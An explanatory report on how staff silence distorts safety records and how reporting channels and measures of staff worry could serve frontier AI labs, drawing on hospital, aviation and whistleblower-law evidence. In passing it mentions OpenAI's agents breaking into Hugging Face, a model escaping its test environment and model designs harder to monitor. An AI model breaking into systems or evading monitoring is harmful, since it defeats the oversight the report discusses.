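In practice, the reasons overlap. A frightened employee may prefer to believe the evidence is weak, and saying "it wouldn't have changed anything" is more comfortable than admitting fear. Surveys that ask people why they stayed silent therefore probably understate fear somewhat.

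### The medication-error study

The best-known evidence on how silence distorts a safety record comes from hospitals. In the early 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson joined a study of how often hospital patients received the wrong drug or dose. Trained medical investigators measured the errors in eight units. Edmondson measured how well each unit worked as a team, using its members' ratings of their nurse manager, their relationships and their performance. She expected the better teams to make fewer mistakes.

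Edmondson (1996) reported in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* that detected error rates were higher in units whose members rated their manager and their unit more highly. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units seemed to be making more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

Good teams might have made more mistakes, or they might have hidden fewer. To find out which, Edmondson brought in a second researcher, who interviewed staff in the eight units and watched them work. She didn't tell this researcher her results or her hypothesis, so that neither would influence the descriptions. The units differed greatly in how people treated mistakes. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses said it was normal to document mistakes. They also said they were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about one, because the drugs were so toxic.

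In one of the units with stricter managers, Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse who had made an error and "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers in these units tended to wear business suits, while those in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with their staff. Edmondson called the atmosphere in the open units psychological safety, which roughly means that people don't expect to be humiliated or punished for admitting a mistake or raising a problem.

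She concluded that a detected error rate depends at least on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She added that willingness may be the larger influence where errors have serious consequences. For example, if two units each make 100 errors, and staff report 50 in one and 5 in the other, the first unit's record looks ten times worse.

The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them, so it cannot show that the well-run units were safer, or even equally safe. Some of the gap in recorded errors may have been real. The second researcher's work is the strongest evidence, because the researcher did not know the error rates and still found a difference in openness that matched them. The problem arose even though trained investigators were collecting the data. Outsiders who investigate errors still depend a good deal on what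 staff are willing to tell them.

Edmondson found these differences between wards of the same hospital. In Harvard Magazine she attributed them to small work groups, typically of 4 to 20 people, and to the particular doctors and nurse managers in them. If labs are similar, a company of 5,000 people has hundreds of different climates, and a new manager can change how much a team reports even if the team's work stays the same.

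### More danger or more trust

Employees can voice more concern because danger has risen or because their trust has grown. Suppose a lab received 30 reports of safety faults last quarter and 60 this quarter. A board that treats the increase as a sign of danger may order an inspection of a team whose only change was a better manager. If the inspection feels like a punishment, the team will report less next time. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, and misreading it is probably more dangerous because few boards investigate an apparent improvement.

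The European Commission's chapter suggests asking employees whether they feel able to speak up. Their answers can help explain a change in the number of reports. If reports double while employees feel no more comfortable speaking up, greater danger is the more likely cause. If both rise together, trust may explain much of the increase. However, employees who are afraid to report a fault may also be afraid to admit that fear to their employer.

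A better check uses faults that the company has found by other means. Suppose automated monitoring detects 40 faults in a quarter, and staff had independently reported 10 of them. Staff then seem to report about a quarter of the faults that exist. If they reported 30 faults altogether, the true total is roughly

40 × 30 / 10 = 120.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many tagged fish they catch again. Suppose monitoring again finds 40 faults the next quarter, while staff reports rise to 60. If staff reported 20 of those 40, the estimated total is 40 × 60 / 20, which is still 120, so the whole increase in reports came from greater willingness to report. If they again reported only 10 of the 40, the estimate doubles to 240, so the increase came from more faults.

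The method assumes that staff are as likely to report a fault that monitoring missed as one that it caught. That is often untrue, since monitoring and staff both tend to pick up the most glaring faults, and the estimate will then be too low. The method also works only for concerns about specific faults, because no monitoring system can produce an independent list of bad decisions, let alone of reasons to fear the direction of AI.

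### Silence among AI engineers

Much of the research on silence concerns nurses and office workers such as consultants, and lab staff may differ. They can find another job more easily than most people, which should make them less afraid to speak up. But many own shares in their employer, and the safety field is small enough that a reputation for being difficult could reach their next employer.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes an interview study at the university that comes closer to the labs. Alessia Vlasceanu and her supervisor, Caroline Jay, studied AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could readily name problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many also described safeguards they wanted to build but felt unable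 to put into practice. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency".

The obstacles the engineers described were mostly mundane: box-ticking compliance, deadlines, and rewards for speed over careful work. Vlasceanu also said that raising concerns hurt her interviewees professionally. Fear and futility are both reasons for silence here, but the interviews suggest a further difficulty for a poll. When a company rewards only delivery, engineers have to justify the time it takes to investigate a suspicion properly, so a vague worry may never become a definite one.

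Interviews like these can show how employees come to stay silent, but not how often they do. The engineers came from several industries, and they mainly named risks from ordinary deployed systems, not the risk of a model escaping its test environment. The researchers plan a larger survey, which could provide more evidence of how common silence is.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest documented case of a lab using financial pressure to discourage criticism is from 2024. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, declined to sign. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, this put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI has since withdrawn the terms.

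After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers. It said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the promise unless the promise bound both sides. AIWI, relying on a LessWrong forum post, reports that over 500 people had been under such agreements and that only five have been publicly confirmed as released. The second figure is a poor measure of how many people are free to speak, because most of those released had no reason to announce it.

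The agreements took effect when someone left, so they did not directly stop a current employee from telling a manager about a fault. But they made it harder for those who stayed to learn why colleagues had left, and they showed staff how much of their own wealth depended on the company's goodwill. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) about a broader "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. That was one former employee's view, and it concerned publishing rather than warning a superior.

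Employees who know their company has a tool for tracing leaks may well answer an anonymous survey as though it were signed, even though tracing a leak is not the same as identifying survey respondents. AIWI lists a case from February 2026 in which OpenAI's security team gave a customised version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents. The team compared news stories based on leaks with this material to find out which employees had access to the leaked information. Companies have legitimate reasons to trace leaks. AIWI compiled its cases from public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

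### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom the newspaper later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its investigation found they had mishandled such information outside established procedures. The Journal reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI added that the dismissals "were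 not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

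Frontier labs have reasonable grounds for strict confidentiality. They hold information that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, and an unauthorised disclosure can be dangerous even when it is well intentioned. Strict rules can also help employees raise concerns internally, because people discuss problems more freely when they expect the discussion to stay inside the company.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they published on 8 October. They say they followed the company's working norms and contacted outsiders only as their jobs required. They also deny being the source of a press leak about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

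Their accounts of the three cases differ. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had allowed to examine records of the Hugging Face incident. The letter describes an unprecedented investigation, during which the company was still writing its policies. Korbak says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing.

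Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to human monitoring. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew of this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and, the letter says, told the executive within minutes.

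OpenAI and the three researchers agree on some of the facts. Wang acknowledges opening the email, and Balesni acknowledges sharing materials with outsiders. The two sides disagree about whether the rules allowed what the three did and about the company's motive. Outside observers cannot settle the matter, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation and the researchers, like the company, have a stake in the dispute.

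Whether the remaining staff keep raising concerns depends less on who is right about the dismissals than on what those staff believe. If they think their colleagues broke a clear rule, they can follow the rule and go on raising concerns. If they cannot tell what was forbidden, the cautious ones will hold back, and may avoid conversations that the company would have welcomed. The letter makes this argument, and says that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them had made former colleagues afraid. It was written by people who had left the company only the week before and presumably still had friends there, but nobody has published a measurement of that fear.

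The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to reaffirm publicly that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company. OpenAI told NPR that it agreed with their recommendations. Written rules would reduce the uncertainty, whichever account of the dismissals is true.

OpenAI's staff had spoken up before this. According to the letter, 394 of them signed a petition in July 2026 for slower frontier development. But signing alongside hundreds of colleagues exposes a person much less than telling a manager, alone, that a particular test was inadequate. The signers also told the board about a general fear, not a fault that someone could inspect. If a staff poll at OpenAI had shown less worry in the last quarter of 2026 than in the summer, the board could not have treated the decline as good news without first checking whether people had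 become more afraid to answer.

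## What anonymous reporting systems catch and miss

A company can let employees who are afraid to speak up report problems without revealing their identity to their managers. In an anonymous system, nobody knows who sent a report, while in a confidential system the recipient knows but keeps the name secret, and can call the reporter back with questions. US aviation has run a confidential system since 1976, and researchers have studied what gets reported through the systems at hospitals and large companies.

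### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed on its approach to Washington. An incident at United Airlines two months earlier had foreshadowed the crash, but United had shared the information only inside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following May, and soon asked NASA to receive the reports instead. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them.

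NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system handles a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends a report online or by post. A strip at the top of the form carries the reporter's name and address.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how to handle it. The analysts are themselves experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
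3. If the report describes a hazard, they can alert an organisation able to fix it, leaving out anything that would identify the reporter.
4. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for detailed study. They may phone a reporter to clarify something.
5. They return the strip to the reporter as proof of having reported, and delete the name, address and time stamp from their own files.
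6. The finished record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

NASA says that the system has never breached a reporter's identity.

Reporting can also protect people from punishment for their own mistakes. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of the date when he or she should have noticed it.

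NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. It sends bulletins about urgent problems and notices about less urgent ones, and discusses some of them in a monthly call with the FAA and others. By the end of 2023 it had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports.

Frontier labs could copy most of these steps, but they would find it harder to hide who reported. Thousands of pilots might have noticed a confusing sign at a big airport, while perhaps six people know about a particular test of an unreleased model, so deleting the author's name from a report about that test does little to hide who wrote it. An outside recipient could make authors harder to identify by collecting reports from several labs and publishing them in groups, though the delay would leave less time to act on the warnings.

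### Why report counts are not accident rates

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, about 22 times as many. Flying in the United States became much safer over that period, so the number of reports does not measure how dangerous flying is. Reports also fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet.

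Reporting is voluntary, so the reports are not a random sample of what goes wrong. Nobody knows whether a thousand reports of one kind of error represent most of the cases or a small fraction of them. NASA also does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

Changing how people report can change the number of reports even if the number of incidents stays the same. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a new programme that drew far more reports from air traffic controllers than they had ever sent before. Officials said the reports had also become more candid and detailed. The protection from punishment probably skews the record too, because a pilot who has just broken a rule has a much stronger reason to file within ten days than a pilot who saw somebody else break one.

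### What hospital staff leave out

Unreported aviation incidents are hard to count because nobody has a full independent list of incidents. Hospitals come closer to having such a list because they keep patients' medical records.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the Inspector General's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), used patient records to check how much harm hospitals' own reporting systems captured. Investigators drew a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, who had left hospital in October 2008. After a first screening of the records, physicians examined 420 cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, though not always through error. The investigators then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems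 had captured each event. Hospitals replied about 293 of the events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14%.

Staff were no better at reporting the most serious events. They had reported only 2 of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, so the failure to report was not due to the lack of one.

Hospital administrators thought that staff had not seen 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 harms connected with catheters. A fall is sudden and easily recognised as an incident, whereas an infection develops over days and can come to seem normal.

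These were administrators' guesses about other people's reasons, and an administrator would probably rather blame confusion than fear. The hospitals may also have failed to find some reports two years after the event, so the true figure could be somewhat above 14%. Still, the pattern suggests that anonymity alone would not have produced most of the missing reports, because people do not report what they do not recognise as a problem. HHS OIG recommended giving staff a list of events to report. A lab could make a similar list that includes gradual problems as well as sudden ones. Without prompting, engineers will probably report a model that deletes a database, but they may not report that reviewers have been approving its work a little faster every month.

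Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of detecting harm in the same patients. They used 795 records from October 2004 at three large American hospitals with strong safety programmes. In the first method, trained reviewers searched each record for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result, and investigated any they found, and a physician confirmed the result. The second used a computer to screen discharge codes, and the third was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting. American Medical News (2011) printed the results by severity.

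| Harm to the patient | Record review | Computer screening | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, longer hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

At one of the hospitals, Classen and colleagues also checked all three methods against an even more detailed review. Record review had identified 94.9% of the patients who had been harmed, while voluntary reports had identified none. Voluntary reports had also wrongly flagged no one, but that isn't evidence of accuracy, because a reporting channel that nobody uses can't produce false alarms.

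The comparison is a little unfair to the staff because Classen and colleagues counted every injury from care, preventable or not. A nurse may see no reason to report a side effect that doctors expected. But that does not explain why staff reported none of the deaths.

HHS OIG's follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that the problem had persisted among patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events. The hospitals had missed 49% of them, and investigators could not tell whether they had caught another 16%. The newer study also counted events that other surveillance systems had caught, so it does not show that staff were reporting more than in 2008.

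More information is lost after someone reports an event. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after 5, fewer than 2% of all 293 events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had passed on to the authorities only 5 of the 15 captured events that the rules required them to report. A regulator who relied on labs to forward their employees' warnings could lose information in the same way.

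### Corporate hotlines

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. They used records of nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 US public companies, obtained from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for employers. The finding suggests that a high number of reports is not mainly a sign of trouble at a company.

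CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier draft, which covered just over 900 companies. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, roughly the difference between an average company and one whose hotline is used more than those of five-sixths of the others, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. Greater hotline use was not associated with more reports to outside regulators.

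Stubben and Welch think that reports help managers fix problems before they become expensive, which is plausible, but their data cannot establish it. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, without either causing the other. In the draft, companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less. The researchers controlled for related variables, but nobody has a good measure of traits such as managers' honesty. A hotline may also give a company time to settle a complaint quietly before it reaches a court, which would reduce lawsuits without making anyone safer.

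About 55% of the reports in the study concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, while 8.1% concerned workplace safety and 0.7% accounting. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether a hotline would reveal a rare technical catastrophe. The accounting share fell after a 2010 law offered rewards to people who reported to regulators. Some employees may have reported outside the company instead, so the decline may not mean that accounting became more honest.

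The study gives a board good reason not to treat a high number of reports as an alarm or to reward managers for a low one. But a board can't use it to tell why a company's reports have doubled since last quarter. Edmondson faced the same ambiguity in her study of medication errors.

### What a count, a cluster and a single report can show

A count of reports, excluding duplicates and mistakes, gives a rough lower limit on how many problems exist. It also shows that people are using the channel. It does not show how common the problems are, or whether they are becoming more common, without other evidence of what share of problems people report. If a team that usually reports every month suddenly stops, someone should find out why.

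A cluster of reports from one place or about one thing shows the company where to look, but clusters also occur by chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab has 200 teams and each files an average of two reports a quarter. If reports arrive at random, any given team has only about a 0.5% chance of filing seven or more in a quarter, but there is about a 60% chance that at least one of the 200 will. The content of the reports is better evidence than their number. If people who do not work together describe the same failing monitor on different days, the monitor is probably failing. If several people saw the same failure on the same afternoon, their reports describe one event, which is why NASA merges such reports into one record.

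A single detailed report can reveal a hazard if somebody can check it, even without an estimate of how often the problem occurs. In 2023 NASA passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standard but could be hard to see in bad weather, and said it would enlarge and move a painted cross. Another notice described a discrepancy in how two charts showed a holding pattern, which the FAA confirmed. A third concerned procedures at Charlotte, where the airport concluded that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions.

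The main advantage of a reporting channel over a poll of how worried people are is that colleagues can check specific reports. Checking a report of a specific fault often takes less than an hour, so a mistaken one wastes little time. A single report is much weaker evidence of bad decision-making, because a manager can usually defend each decision separately. Several independent accounts of the same habit are better evidence of that problem than a single good account.

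### The channels open to lab staff

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most heavily trained AI models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting danger. The company must give an employee who files a report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

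California's SB 53 covers few employees, only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who sets up a server and notices something wrong may not be included. Other employees keep California's general protection for reporting violations of the law, but SB 53 does not require the company to offer them the anonymous channel.

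The law also covers a narrow range of subjects. A report must concern a violation of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An employee who notices missing entries in a test log would have to connect them with a disaster on that scale. Hospital staff failed to report most harm even when the patient was in front of them and their employer wanted all of it reported. A lab that wants to learn about small oddities will need a channel that accepts a much broader range of reports than the law requires.

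To use the anonymous channel, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause" for that belief. The protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but it does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway.

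SB 53 has no equivalent of the FAA's leniency towards people who report their own mistakes. Similar leniency might have protected Jasmine Wang at OpenAI, who says she promptly reported opening a sensitive message by accident. However, the FAA's rule excludes people with a recent violation, and OpenAI alleges repeated violations. Without a rule like this, the employee who knows most about an accident may hide it for fear of punishment.

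In Europe, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can report directly to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, through the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim, the office should acknowledge a report within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

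The tool opened before EU protection against retaliation for reports about the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office began enforcing the act the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* cites Karl Koch, founder of AIWI, who argued that existing product safety rules may have partly protected earlier reporters. Koch also compared the tool with the practice of American regulators, who accept tips from abroad although they can do little to protect the people who send them. An engineer in San Francisco can presumably report to the AI Office, but may not be able to rely on European law for protection against being fired.

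The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would let staff report a security flaw or safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the bill in its original committee. It had not become law by December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

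*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that lab staff wanted an AI whistleblower law because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks staff fear are not illegal. SB 53 partly fills that gap in California by also protecting reports of danger.

The companies also have their own policies on raising concerns. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that none of the other six companies it graded had published a full policy. SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights but does not require them to publish their internal procedures. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check who reads employees' reports at a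 given lab, or whether that person answers to the executive whose project was reported.

### Whether staff know and trust them

SB 53 should make the employees it covers more aware of the reporting channel. A company must either display a notice of their rights at all times, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and get an acknowledgement. Everyone else at the company may still know nothing about the channel.

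Distrust will be harder to remove. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote publicly that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such a case discourages remaining staff because hardly anyone could prove retaliation. They campaign for stronger protection, and a handful of disputes cannot show what share of lab staff distrust the channels. But an employee deciding whether to report knows about as much about these cases as the public does, and may prefer not to take the risk.

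The first official figures on use are due from 1 January 2027, when the California Attorney General must start publishing an annual anonymized summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary need not include reports that employees send to their own companies through the anonymous channel, so the public may never learn how many there are. Because so few companies and employees are covered, the Attorney General's count could easily be zero. That could mean that the labs are safe, that staff resolved problems internally, or that staff did not know about the hotline or were afraid to use it.

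## Staff worry measured as data in hospitals and hazardous industries

A count of voluntary reports is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many problems staff didn't report. Researchers can avoid this by asking the same group for a rating on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything is wrong, and checking the ratings against what happened. They have done this most thoroughly with hospital nurses, who rate how worried they are about each patient.

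### Nurses' worry about a patient

Ward staff in many hospitals can call a rapid response team to a patient who is getting worse. Abnormal vital signs are one reason to call, but a nurse's worry is often enough on its own. Worry is the most common reason for calling the team, according to *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019). Hospitals rely on it even though, as *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) points out, it is not always clear what nurses mean by it.

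In a 2015 review, *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Gooske Douw and colleagues in the Netherlands found that nurses often described being worried before a patient's vital signs changed. But these early studies were retrospective. A nurse who knows that a patient nearly died may remember having been uneasy, and a study that starts from such patients cannot count false alarms.

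Douw's team then had nurses on three surgical wards of a university hospital record, once a shift and whenever they felt worried, whether they were worried and which of nine signs they had noticed. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* lists the signs, some of which are physical, such as changes in breathing or circulation, while others are closer to a hunch, such as a recovery that is not going as expected. Of 3,522 patients, 97 went unexpectedly to intensive or high-dependency care and 5 died unexpectedly, 2.9% in all.

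Worry alone predicted these events fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This was slightly below the 0.86 for an ordinary early warning score based on vital signs. The nine signs together scored 0.85. Adding the vital-sign score to them raised the area to 0.91, so the nurses had noticed things that the vital signs missed.

The Dutch data also show that nurses' worry can come before the standard alarm. *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) examined patients whose vital signs had changed too little to trigger a call to the rapid response team. Nurses had recorded worry significantly more often about those who later deteriorated than about those who did not. The comparison does not show how many hours before the alarm the worry came.

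### Worry as a number

Romero-Brufau and colleagues measured worry with a single score. Nurses on four units of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, scored each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and updated the score if it changed. A 0 or 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating, and 2, 3 and 4 meant increasing worry. The units collected 93% of the expected forms, covering 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift).

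Nurses were rarely worried. The starting score was 0 or 1 in almost 98% of the shifts that had one recorded. The researchers counted a score of 3 or 4 as an alarm, along with any 2 that led the nurse to ask a doctor or other clinician to come. Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined each of the 492 alarms, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 380 (77%) as real deterioration. The other 112 were false alarms, or about one for every 280 patient-shifts.

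The alarms look much less accurate if only transfers to intensive care count as real trouble. A score of 3 or 4 was about 18 times as likely in the 24 hours before a transfer as at other times, and a score of 4 about 40 times as likely. But Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the risk of transfer after a 3 or 4 at only 2.6% a day, against a baseline of 0.15%. That baseline looks too low, because the study recorded 76 transfers in what must have been about 10,400 patient-days, or roughly 0.7% a day. With that baseline, the risk after a 3 or 4 would be nearer 12%. On either figure, most of the patients nurses worried about stayed on the ward, some of them probably because a doctor came in time.

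The study reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 for transfers within 24 hours, and a minimum hit rate follows from it. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen period before a transfer has a higher score than a randomly chosen quiet period, counting a tie as half. The researchers calculated it with three levels of worry: 0 or 1, 2, and 3 or more. Let *h* be the share of transfers that followed a score of at least 2. The remaining transfers, with the lowest level of worry, can at best tie with quiet periods, so the area cannot be more than

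*h* + (1 − *h*) / 2.

This can reach 0.92 only if *h* is at least 84%, so few patients can have gone to intensive care without a nurse first recording some worry.

A much smaller study reported the hit rate directly. Nurses on six wards rated 313 patients with a different questionnaire, the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale. Within 24 hours, ten of the patients had died, needed an emergency call or gone unexpectedly to intensive care. The scale had flagged nine of the ten, along with roughly 22 of the other patients (about 7%), so about 29% of its alarms were correct. A standard vital-sign score had flagged three of the ten and about 3% of the others. With only ten events, the 95% confidence interval for the scale's hit rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

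*Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* reports that vital-sign scores usually have an area under the curve of 0.70 to 0.80. The Mayo nurses' figure was higher, but they were predicting transfers within the next day, which is easier than predicting death in hospital or within 30 days, as the vital-sign scores mostly did. The Dutch study tested worry and vital signs on the same patients, and vital signs did slightly better.

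Worry also helps cause some of the events it predicts. Mayo nurses who raised a score to 4 called a clinician 98% of the time, and 63% of such scores led to a rapid response call within a day. Nurses can call the rapid response team themselves, so these calls don't independently confirm that their worry was justified. Transfers to intensive care are a better test because a doctor has to agree to them, and the blinded reviewers' judgements are better still.

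Experience made a modest difference. Reviewers confirmed 79% of the alarms from nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% of those from newer nurses. On 611 patient-shifts, a senior nurse also scored the patient independently, and the two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But two people who nearly always answer "no", as these nurses did, will agree most of the time even if they are guessing.

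### Reading worry from what nurses do

Researchers led by Sarah Rossetti at Columbia University built a system called CONCERN that infers nurses' worry from electronic records instead of asking them about it. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check more often and at unusual times, and the record shows these checks. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* gives the example of a white blood cell count taken at 2 a.m. Whatever the result, it is informative that somebody wanted the test at that hour.

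Nurses also write their concerns in the record, but colleagues rarely read these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. The CONCERN system uses machine learning to turn nurses' charting patterns into an hourly risk rating of green, yellow or red, which the whole care team can see.

Rossetti and colleagues published a randomised trial of CONCERN in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems either to use the system or to continue usual care, and followed about 60,000 admissions over a year. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others. The raw rate was therefore 42% lower with the system, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* puts the reduction in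 the risk of death at over 35%, presumably after adjusting for differences between patients. It also reports that the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, and that patients went home more than half a day sooner.

The CONCERN trial is the strongest evidence that staff worry can work as a warning, because it tested whether using the signal saved lives, not only whether the signal was accurate. The overview of vital-sign scores found limited and inconsistent evidence that the scores improve outcomes. The CONCERN trial cannot separate the benefit of better predictions from the benefit of prompting doctors and nurses to talk about a patient. It also randomised 74 units rather than 60,000 individual patients, so chance differences between units matter more than the number of patients suggests.

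Patients in the CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to go to intensive care, but fewer of them died. Anyone who counted transfers as harm would have concluded that the system made patients worse. Any organisation that acts on its warnings will have the same trouble evaluating them. If a lab investigates more often after worry rises, it will probably record more faults, even as it becomes safer.

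CONCERN also avoids much of the problem of silence, because nurses do not have to admit they are worried or even have put the worry into words. At a lab, the closest equivalent might be an engineer who reruns a test that has already passed or reads the logs late at night. Nobody has tested whether such behaviour predicts anything, and engineers have many other reasons to work late.

### Safety climate and accidents

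A nurse's worry concerns one patient, but researchers who study hazardous workplaces more often ask employees about the whole organisation, and in particular about its *safety climate*, their shared view of how much it values safety in practice. Typical questions are whether managers would stop a job that had become dangerous, or whether they ignore shortcuts when work is behind schedule.

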